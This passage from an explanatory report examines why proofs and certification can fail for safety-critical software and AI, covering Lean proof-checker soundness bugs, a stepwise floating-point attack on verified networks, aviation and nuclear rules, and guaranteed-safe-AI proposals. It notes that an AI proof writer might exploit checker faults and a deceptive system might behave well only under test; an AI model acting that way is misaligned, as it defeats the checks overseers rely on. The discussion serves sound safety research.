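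Later that month, Symbolic Software also found an error that made some of the proofs' axioms logically false. A checker can accept a proof of anything from such an axiom, so a proof that relies on one establishes nothing, even if the code is right. Part of the disagreement seems to be over whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code. That makes no difference to the failure rate, because a wrong specification can cause a failure whatever it is called.

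### When the checker accepts a false proof

People trusted proof checkers more than specifications because a checker's core is small and widely used. In the summer of 2026, several people showed that Lean would accept false theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes an error in the kernel, the core that checks each step. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This error mattered little because an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program alongside the checker, and such a program could already get bad proofs accepted in simpler ways.

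The next error was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, as quoted by skybrian, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction three days later, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report. The same error got past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from an untrusted source.

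A second checker, nanoda, did not have this error. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that nanoda had recently had an unrelated error, and that Kumar had shown how a single proof could exploit both. Two checkers are good protection against an honest mistake, which would have to hit a weakness in each by accident, but less so against an author who is looking for weaknesses in both.

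In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a bogus proof that relied on a fault in how Lean cuts up text. The fault was outside Lean's kernel, but it affected every stable version of Lean up to that point. Other verification tools have had similar problems. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in cvc5, a program that many verification tools use to settle logical questions automatically.

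These errors are weak evidence against ordinary proofs, because a person trying to prove that a sorting routine works is very unlikely to stumble on a strange construction that breaks the kernel. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the proof, especially if its training rewarded any proof that the checker accepts. As explained in Section 6, the writer of a proof need not be trustworthy because the checker rejects wrong steps. If the writer might find and use faults in the checker, this is true only to the extent that the checker has no faults. AI systems can also help developers find the faults first, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

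### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

Proofs about neural networks can also fail because most verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round after every step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and adding 1 afterwards gives 1. Different programs for running the same network do such steps in different orders, so their results can differ.

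Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on networks that classify small images. Their target, the tool MIPVerify, is supposed either to prove that no permitted change to an image alters its label or to produce a change that does. They worked in three steps:

1. They dimmed an image until the tool could only just prove that its label was safe.
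2. They used the tool to find the permitted variant that came closest to getting a different label.
3. They made random changes of about two ten-millionths to that variant until the rounding errors tipped it over.

The network then gave the altered image a different label, although the tool had proved that no permitted variant could do so. Jia and Rinard found such images for all five ways of running the network that they tried. They also built networks for which a second tool, CROWN, gave wrong results. This is a risk for a buyer who relies on verification to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger.

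Their attack needed images of carefully chosen brightness, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found violations for unaltered test images. Even so, a camera would rarely produce an input so close to the edge by chance, so rounding probably adds little to the failure rate unless someone is attacking the system. To account for rounding, a tool can include the largest possible rounding error in its bounds, or engineers can use networks that calculate only with whole numbers. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a tool's settings is not enough.

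### Wrong hazards, wrong conditions and corrupted data

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was much too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The program did what its requirements specified. The mistake was in Boeing's hazard assessment, which graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. In the crashes, the pilots faced several alarms at once and did not regain control.

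The grade set the allowed failure rate, which is 10,000 times higher for a major failure condition than for a catastrophic one. Because the assessment did not class the result of an MCAS failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not stop Boeing from letting MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. A proof that MCAS met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

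A program can also meet a sensible requirement and still fail because its designers thought the situation impossible. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 1997 American Airlines flight in which an Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. An onboard monitor was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of corrupted data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor, working as designed, treated the readings as evidence of a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover.

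Hardware faults can defeat a correct program even in conditions its designers foresaw. On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring people on board. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. At the end of November, it called for immediate changes to about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, more than half of those in service. Most only needed to go back to an earlier software version, but some older ones needed new hardware.

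Going back to older software can solve a hardware problem because programs differ in how well they tolerate corrupted data. For example, one program may check a number against a second copy before using it, while another may not. Both work correctly when the memory does, so a proof that assumes perfect memory can't show which tolerates corruption better. Engineers can do better by proving that the program gives a safe result even if any one number in memory changes, but they then have to estimate how often two change at once. Zhao and colleagues set a minimum failure rate in their calculations for driverless cars for a similar reason. A tyre can burst on a motorway however good the software is, so no proof about the software can justify claiming a failure rate below the rate of such events.

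### A tested system backed by one that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby make the best argument that proof can still help with extreme targets. They consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults, so the target for that system was a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. The backup is hard-wired and so much simpler that its designers might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

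Engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, as Section 3 explained. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the probability of failure on demand, p_A, only for the complex channel, A. For the simple channel, B, they use the probability of imperfection, p_B, which is the chance that B contains any fault that could make it fail when needed. The probability of perfection is 1 − p_B.

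The derivation is short. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

With p_A = 10⁻⁴ and p_B = 10⁻³, the chance of a joint failure is at most 10⁻⁷ per demand. If the grid needs its emergency function once a year, that is one failure in ten million years, or about 10⁻¹¹ per hour. Testers can support the figure for p_A with about 30,000 failure-free trials, but no feasible test could support 10⁻⁷ directly.

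A's failure probability can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because B either contains a fault or doesn't, whatever the weather. If A's failure probability is already known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. Two ordinary failure probabilities can't be multiplied this way, because an ice storm raises both.

Littlewood and Rushby are careful to separate this from the assessor's own uncertainty. Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same discovery can raise both estimates. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood a requirement, an assessor should suspect that B's designers misunderstood it too. Their solution is to add a term, C, for causes that would defeat both channels:

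P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for common-cause faults. With the numbers above, the total becomes 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from C. But for a function that the grid needs once a year, 10⁻⁵ per demand is only about 10⁻⁹ per hour. For equipment that rarely has to act, the argument can therefore reach aviation's figure if the assessor accepts C and p_B.

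The value of p_B is the harder of the two to defend for any particular program. Testing cannot establish perfection, although one failure can refute it. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ as credible for a simple channel with a thorough, machine-checked proof. But they admit that nobody has experience assessing such numbers, and they use a cautious 10⁻² in their example.

The record of similar programs is one source of evidence, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* develops this approach. By the rule in Section 5 for an observer who starts from ignorance, if all n earlier attempts succeeded, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(n + 2). A claim of 10⁻³ would therefore require about 1,000 earlier programs, all perfect. Far fewer comparable verified programs exist, and a program that has not failed yet may still be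 imperfect.

The existing record is mixed. All three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied had faults, so 10⁻³ would be absurd for software of that kind. But those were prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines that had to work over an unreliable network. A program that compares a current with a limit and opens a breaker might have a hundred lines, and it counts as perfect as long as it never fails to open the breaker when it should. For such a program, 10⁻² seems easy to defend and 10⁻³ arguable. Its specification deserves most of the scrutiny, since the record suggests that the specification is more likely to contain a fault than the proof is.

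The same reasoning applies to a complex controller that runs continuously under a simple monitor, with the controller's rate of dangerous errors replacing p_A. If an AI controller makes 10⁻⁶ dangerous errors per hour and the monitor has a 10⁻³ chance of being imperfect, the joint rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour, plus a term for anything the two share, such as a meter. The system that responds to the monitor's alarm must also work. Showing that the controller's rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour takes three million hours of operation, or about four months on 1,000 machines.

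A monitor also introduces a new danger, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. A needless warning to a dispatcher does little harm, but a needless disconnection could start the blackout it was meant to prevent. Where false alarms are dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby think the monitor's probability of imperfection with respect to false alarms may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

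### Statistical guarantees for neural networks

A neural network can hardly take the part of the simple channel. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that possible perfection is out of reach for networks in real applications, because failures are too easy to find and there is usually no full specification to prove. They propose to settle for a guarantee of the form

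P(error ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

This means that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the network errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs it will receive.

Bensalem and colleagues add a runtime monitor built from examples. Engineers record the network's internal values for many inputs whose right answers they know. They group similar records and draw a box around each group, marking it good or bad according to whether the network was right. In operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer if the new internal values fall in a good box and rejects it if they fall in a bad one. Bensalem and colleagues then use statistics to bound the error rate inside each box and how often new inputs will fall outside all of them. They leave combining these bounds into one guarantee for later work.

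The guarantee does not ensure that the network handles any particular input correctly. A proof about the emergency program covers the worst ice storm that its world model allows, whereas a network with ε = 10⁻⁴ may fail in every ice storm if storms are rare enough. Like any test result, the guarantee also stops applying if the climate changes or an attacker chooses the inputs. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their guarantee is weaker than a proof that failures never occur. They consider such a proof infeasible because nobody can foresee everything in an open environment.

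The number of samples also limits how small ε can be. As in any test, supporting 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 correctly handled inputs, and here every box needs that many. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the statistical tools that Bensalem and colleagues suggest, can require far more. Under it, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of samples. For ε = 10⁻³ and 95% confidence, this requires about 1.5 million samples.

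A stricter monitor can lower the error rate by accepting fewer of the network's answers. A monitor that rejected every answer would let no errors through, but it would also make the network useless.

A statistical guarantee can still supply p_A in Littlewood and Rushby's formula. An error rate of one in 10,000 uses could be acceptable for a network that chooses which customers to disconnect, if a small proved program then checks the current in every line and disconnects more customers where necessary. Nobody can write such a checking program for a network that detects ice in camera images, so ε is the only number the engineers have.

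## What evidence do aviation and nuclear regulators accept in place of measurement?

Before a new airliner enters service, nobody can measure whether its critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. Aviation regulators instead accept a calculated failure rate for the hardware and records showing that the software's developers followed a strict process. British nuclear regulators accept similar records but limit how much reliability anyone may claim from them. Neither approach fits neural networks well, and regulators are still working out what to accept instead.

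### How regulators certify an airliner

Suppose three identical computers control an aircraft's elevators, and any one of them is enough to fly safely. If each computer's hardware fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, independently of the others, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹². Engineers can support the 10⁻⁴ rate with about 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, so they can argue that all three will fail together at a rate well below 10⁻⁹ per hour without testing anything for a billion hours. They also have to look for causes that could disable all three at once, such as a lightning strike.

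All three computers run the same program, however, and a fault in it could stop all three at once. The calculation does not include such a fault. Instead, the software gets a design assurance level from A to E, depending on the worst failure it could cause. For each level except E, where a failure would have no effect on safety, a standard called DO-178C lists objectives that the developers must meet. For example, reviewers must have checked the requirements for accuracy and consistency. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept this standard.

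| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every decision, and the separate effect of each condition in it |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the code |

DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to software at any level. Engineers often see charts that put Level A next to a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reproduces one. Both follow from the same severity grade, but meeting the 71 objectives for Level A does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

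Many of the objectives concern traceability. Durand and colleagues explain that developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. This also exposes code that corresponds to no requirement and might do something unintended.

The last column of the table shows how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, describes the strictest measure, which applies at Level A. Suppose a program opens a breaker if a line is overloaded and another line can take the load. Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, and one where each holds without the other. The breaker should open only in the first test, so comparing it with each of the others shows that changing either condition alone changes the outcome. If the programmer had forgotten to check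 the other line, the program would fail one of the tests. For a decision with ten conditions, as few as eleven tests can be enough, although there are 1,024 combinations.

A supplement to the standard, DO-333, lets developers use formal verification to meet some of the objectives. For example, a proof that a routine meets its detailed requirements can replace tests of that routine. The developers must justify the proof method, state its assumptions, and still run some tests on the actual flight computer. Like the other process evidence, a proof does not establish a failure rate for the software.

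### Does aviation's record vindicate the process?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that shows a system meets its safety requirements. They attribute the accidents to requirements that did not deal with all the hazards, as with the 737 MAX. Verification has this record even though its methods are mostly elementary: code reviews, automated code checks and testing, with very little formal verification.

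Airliners fly roughly 1.6 billion hours in 20 years, assuming 40 million flights a year and two hours per flight. If verification failures caused no accidents in that time, the rate of such accidents is probably below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This limit covers all the software on an aircraft and is far below the budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together.

So the process has worked well for airliners as a whole. But the aircraft flew these hours after regulators had approved them, the same problem Littlewood and Strigini identified with telephone switches. The hours also cover many different programs, and their average doesn't guarantee that the next program will be as good. Nobody has flown a comparable fleet with software that met only half of the 71 objectives, so the record can't show which objectives matter. Cautious designs, experienced engineers and alert pilots may explain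 much of this record.

The calculation in Section 7 suggests one reason the approach works. If the process leaves a 1% chance of a dangerous fault, about 3.7 million failure-free hours bring the expected failure rate to 10⁻⁹. A successful airliner type can fly that many hours in a few years, and its fleet is small at first, when the doubt is greatest. But the 1% is a judgment based on earlier programs, so it is much harder to defend for software developed in a completely different way.

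### The British nuclear limit

Nuclear regulators are more cautious about what a good process can show. In a common position on licensing safety-critical software, regulators from Britain and several other countries are extremely cautious about any claim that a single software-based system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needs a lower probability of failure should expect to add another system, however good the evidence for the first.

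The designers of Sizewell B did so by adding the hard-wired backup described in Section 7. Their target for the software-based main system is 10⁻³ per demand, which is ten times less strict than the limit. Testers can support that target by running about 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure.

The British regulator also expects evidence from people who did not develop the software. At Sizewell B, independent analysts examined the source code with a mathematical tool. To guard against compiler errors, engineers also checked that the program stored in the memory chips matched the source code.

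If the reactor needs its protection system once a year, a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand is about 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Aviation's limit is a hundred times stricter, yet an aircraft may rely on the same program in several computers, though some manufacturers use differently programmed ones. The nuclear approach costs more because a second system needs its own maintenance and can shut the reactor down by mistake. But the safety argument still holds if the software is much less reliable than its assessors believed. A grid operator could treat an AI system the same way, crediting it only with the reliability that tests support and designing the other safeguards to make up the difference.

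### Why the process does not fit a neural network

The FAA's runway-alignment report, which GE engineers wrote and which is not FAA policy, uses a small network to illustrate the difficulty. After an aircraft touches down, a camera photographs the runway. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing, and a flight computer uses both estimates to steer. The network exists, although the system around it is hypothetical. A steering failure at this stage could be catastrophic, so the engineers assumed Level A.

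In a conventional program, a reviewer could point to the lines that calculate the angle. This network has about 2,300 learned numbers, and none of them exists because of a particular requirement. Durand and colleagues note that many models have millions of these numbers, and that nobody can trace how any single number affects the result. Reviewers can still trace the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, but that code would be the same if the network did a different task.

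Test coverage also loses its meaning for neural networks. Every input passes through the whole network, so a single test can exercise 100% of the code, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Testers could instead require every neuron to become active at least once, but Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. A few inputs may activate every neuron, but the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are active together.

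The training data then serve as part of the specification. Goodloe asks what would specify a hummingbird other than a large collection of pictures. In the runway report, the high-level requirement is that the network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but it sets no limit on the error. The detailed requirement is that the data include every known variation in the input that could affect the result, except deliberate attacks.

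Reviewers therefore have to judge whether the pictures cover the task well enough. The network learned from 179,327 pictures, all of one runway in a flight simulator. A quarter of them were night scenes, yet the network's error score on test pictures was four to six times worse at night than at other times. Counting the night pictures alone would not have revealed this problem.

Some neural networks are easier to assess because engineers already know how to do the task without them. Testers can check a collision-avoidance network against a conventional solution and calculate the right answer for any situation. Goodloe recommends building safety-critical networks only for tasks of this kind, or where a precise requirement on the rest of the system can keep the system safe. That would rule out relying on a network alone to recognise objects in camera images, which is the use developers want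 most.

Durand and colleagues prefer to treat the network as a closed box and measure its failure probability, much as engineers do with hardware. In their example, a network that finds the runway is allowed to fail in one approach in 10,000 because conventional components check and limit its output. About 30,000 representative approaches without a failure could support that figure. The method can't support a function that is allowed to fail only once in a billion approaches, for the reasons in Section 5.

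*Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) summarises the National Academies committee's findings on the same gap across industries. The committee found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures. It concluded that bringing learned components into safety-critical systems requires research to close these gaps, along with new standards, regulations and test methods. It also stressed that a safety argument depends on using the system in conditions similar to those its designers considered. For a neural network, the designers have to show that the training and test data represent those conditions.

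### What the rules allow in late 2026

EASA sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people. At AI Level 1, the system helps a person get information or make a decision. At Level 2, it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that Level 3 has two parts, depending on whether a person can override the system. These levels are separate from design assurance levels A to E. A program that only advises the pilot is at AI Level 1, but it could still need a strict design assurance level if bad advice could cause a crash.

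| Body | Status | Design assurance levels open to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA | General rules proposed in November 2025, not yet final in September 2026 | None of the software at Level A or B at first |
| FAA | Roadmap published in 2024, with case-by-case agreements | Starting with uses such as Level D, then stricter ones as experience grows |
| SAE International and EUROCAE | Joint standard still in draft | C and D in the first edition |

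EASA's proposal is meant to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also published draft guidance on AI Level 3, including operations with no person present, but this guidance does not open Levels A and B to AI. EASA also currently rules out systems that keep learning in operation, and it does not give a network a lower assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

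The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. In one, the equipment maker Collins Aerospace replaced a slow algorithm for recommending cruise altitudes with a small neural network. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at Level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on how this evidence could show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, see the project as a model for others. But it is an easy case because the old algorithm can supply the right answers and a bad recommendation does little harm.

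The joint standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is supposed to give both regulators a common basis. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed the standard as a draft due on December 31, 2026. The draft extends the usual development process with steps for managing data, training the network and checking that the version on the aircraft behaves like the trained one. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B.

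According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA objects that the draft focuses on how developers produce a network rather than how well the finished network performs. The agency wants evidence of the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, the effect of small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. Regulators accept evidence about the development process in place of measurement for conventional software, but the FAA wants more measurement for networks because the process reveals less about them.

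Measurement becomes impractical at about the point where the draft standard stops. If testers applied hardware failure limits to networks, Level D would require about 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, and Level C about 300,000, which a hundred simulators could run in four months. Level B would require 30 million hours and Level A three billion. Practice is further behind than the rules. Stroeve and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that no AI system with a medium level of automation was active in aviation operations.

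### Arguing for a network at Level A

The runway report explores what could replace the DO-178C objectives at Level A. It uses the Overarching Properties, three general conditions that the FAA and NASA are considering as another way to approve software that existing standards don't suit:

- **Intent:** the stated behaviour is what people actually want, and nothing is missing.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the statement requires, under foreseeable operating conditions.
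- **Innocuity:** any part that the statement does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Developers may show these in whatever way suits the system. Innocuity is the hardest to show for a network, because nobody can separate the parts of the network that the requirements call for from the parts that they don't. The GE engineers instead try to list every way the network could endanger the aircraft, then write a requirement for each one.

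The network may give a wrong result for an ordinary picture unlike any it was trained on, and it cannot detect the error itself. The design therefore has three cameras, each with its own network, and the flight computer must report a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

Like any vote among similar networks, this remedy fails if all three misjudge a dark runway in the same way, because their outputs then match and the computer gives no warning. The engineers present the three networks as a simple illustration, so a real design might do better. They also concede that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete, and they leave open how to assign a failure probability to a network. Their report therefore outlines a Level A argument but does not provide the evidence to complete it.

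### Assurance cases

Such an argument is a form of assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a grid operator claims that its emergency function fails in at most one call in 1,000. A much simplified case could rest on three further claims:

- The program always brings every line within its limit. The evidence is a machine-checked proof.
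- Keeping the lines within those limits prevents a collapse. The evidence is a set of simulated blackouts and an independent review.
- The meters and breakers work when the program needs them. The evidence is the record of monthly tests.

Together, the three claims must imply the main one. A reviewer might object that the same storm could overload the lines and freeze the breakers shut. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a doubt a defeater. Monthly tests in mild weather do not resolve it, so the operator has to test frozen breakers, exclude ice storms from the claim or openly accept the remaining risk. The doubt and the response stay in the case for later reviewers.

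Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what the evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. For example, tests on simulated blackouts measure how the program behaves in the simulator, so a conclusion about the real grid needs a theory of how the simulator relates to the grid. They see no adequate theory of this kind for AI systems, so a good test result does not justify much confidence about behaviour in use.

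As with a proof, doubt about the argument limits the reliability it can support. Suppose the operator claims a 0.1% probability of failure on demand, but there is a 1% chance that the argument for that figure is wrong. If the function would at worst always fail when the argument is wrong, the probability of failure on demand could be about 1.1%, eleven times the claimed figure.

An assurance case can also make a weak argument look thorough. Bloomfield and Rushby see complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers, since people who want to deploy a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. They suggest that other people write counter-cases, which are arguments that the system is unsafe.

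Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance often addresses the wrong risks. The safety commitments AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul concentrate on malicious users of very capable future systems. Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody explained why these hazards were chosen, though they do not dismiss them. Ordinary errors can also add up to serious harm when millions of people use the same system. Companies also tend to examine only the model, although a faulty update or a person who misunderstands the output can cause an accident too.

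The methods are also too weak for the risks they do address. Companies rely largely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and then adjust the model in response. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because the component that caused the problem also has to prevent it. They would add independent safeguards, and they warn that more of the same testing won't make an everyday system fit for critical use.

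The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but not software by itself, because the danger depends on what the software controls. A company that releases a general-purpose model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or to operate a power grid, so it cannot carry out the hazard analysis for either use. Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers work through some representative uses in full, together with the companies that build the applications.

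They also want the people who approve a system to consider what happens if the approval is a mistake. Regulators were able to ground the 737 MAX, but did so only after two crashes. A grid operator should ask how much damage an AI controller could do before anyone noticed it was unsafe, and whether staff could run the grid without it.

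## Could a general-purpose AI system be given a proved bound on its risk?

Nobody can carry out a hazard analysis for every use of a general-purpose AI system, so some researchers want a mathematical guarantee about the system's effects on the world, whatever task it is doing. Nobody has yet produced one for such a system. Advocates expect AI to do most of the work, while critics think the main difficulties lie outside the proof.

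### A guarantee in three parts

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make the main proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that AI systems that could do as much damage as aircraft or nuclear plants should meet standards at least as strict. They think testing cannot show that a system meets these standards, partly because attackers look for flaws the testers missed and a deceptive system might behave well only when it recognises a test. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, although testers had examined it for months.

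Their alternative combines a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability:

P(violation under m) ≤ ε for every world model m in M

Here M is the set of world models that the engineers consider possible. They only need to know that the right model is in the set, not which one it is.

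Suppose a power grid has three spare transmission lines, and an AI system sends out the repair crews. The world model allows at most one failure or repair an hour. In any hour, a line fails with probability at most 1 in 1,000. If a spare is missing, a crew restores one with probability at least 1 in 10. The specification is that the spares must not run out.

The verifier needs a danger score for each state of the grid. With k spares left, let the score be

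V(k) = (1/100)ᵏ

The score is 10⁻⁶ with three spares and rises to 1 when none are left. With one or two spares left, a possible repair lowers the expected score at least as much as a possible failure raises it, so on average the score does not rise. With all three spares in place, there is nothing to repair, and the expected score can rise by up to

1/1,000 × (10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour

Now freeze the score at 1 if the spares ever run out. The chance that they have run out cannot be greater than the expected score, so

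P(spares run out within T hours) ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁷ × T

That is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for a day and 9 × 10⁻⁴ for a year. Finding a suitable score can be very hard in a real system, but checking one is much easier, so an untrusted AI system can search for one.

The bound still holds if lines fail less often than the model allows. But suppose an ice storm brings down all three spares together in one hour out of 100,000. The true rate is then at least 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the bound. The bound is too low because the world model ruled out such an hour. The engineers can add storms to the model, but nearly all of the new bound will come from an unproved figure taken from weather records.

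Dalrymple and colleagues rank guarantees by strength on a numbered scale. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence from within the same team, explains the main types:

- A yes-or-no proof might establish that the AI system never takes a working line out of service while another is broken.
- A proved limit on a probability, like the one above, is at level 8 or 9.
- An estimate that approaches the right answer as computing time increases is at level 6 or 7. It is weaker because a simulation may not yet have come across the ice storm when somebody has to rely on its result.

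### Is proof the only path?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro go further in *Provably safe systems* (2023), calling proof the only path to advanced AI that people can control. They assume an opponent that is cleverer than any human and will find whatever weakness exists. Even such an opponent, they argue, cannot do something that is provably impossible.

They think language models are too messy inside for anyone to prove much about them. Instead, they propose that an AI system discover how to do a task, write that knowledge out as an ordinary program and attach a proof that the program is safe. Approved hardware would refuse to run any program without a valid proof. AI could write the program and the proof but not the proof checker, which can be very short, since one existing checker has only 300 lines of code.

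In their main example, terrorists want to design a virus with AI and spread it with drones. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety before acting, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every situation that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Because a computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI system may find.

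Proof is the strongest defence against a clever opponent where people can get it, but the theorem does not show that it is the only one. If a computer is safe, a proof of its safety exists, even if that proof is just a list of everything the computer could ever do. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion possible states, so the proof may be too long for anyone to write. Failing to find a proof is therefore not evidence of a flaw, and an attacker may also be unable to find a flaw that exists. The theorem also applies only to a mathematical description of the computer, which may leave out the heat or radio signals that the real one leaks.

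### The gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed these ideas with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which sought the kind of guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme's original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI agent act only within agreed limits.

Building such a system would take three steps. First, AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, which people would then audit. Next, other AI systems would search for proofs, and a formally verified checker would check them. Finally, a training process would turn a powerful model into a neural network simple enough to verify, and that network would do the job. The plan's proposed first uses were balancing an electricity grid, managing supply chains and running clinical trials.

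Dalrymple also wanted to give rival countries a reason to use superhuman AI only through gatekeepers. They might find this in their own interest if gatekeepers could make such AI safe to use within 15 years and meanwhile deliver at least 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

A proved bound on risk would be less familiar than the comparison with aviation suggests. As Section 8 explained, no regulator has a proved bound on how often an airliner's software fails. A gatekeeper would have to provide one for a much less predictable machine.

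### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Andrew Dickson's critique at length. Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain internal bugs but did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. Dickson argues that no physical system in use has a proof of good behaviour in the real world. Such a proof would be worth a great deal of money, so its absence suggests it is out of reach.

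Biology is the hardest case, because to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, a synthesis machine would have to predict what the sequence does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, but the body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) writes in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

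One reply is to prove a narrower prohibition, such as that a machine refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, which doesn't require a model of the body. This safeguard is sensible, but it doesn't stop a virus that is not on the list, and the threat in Tegmark and Omohundro's example was a newly designed virus.

Another reply is that a model can be true without being exact. The bound on the spare lines only needs a limit on how often lines fail, so the engineers don't have to know the condition of every bolt. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a table-tennis robot trained in simulation. Its designers could not easily model the bat's soft rubber, so they represented it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat most human players. But beating most players only requires a model that is usually right, and by the paper's own account, nobody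 had certified a limit on this model's error.

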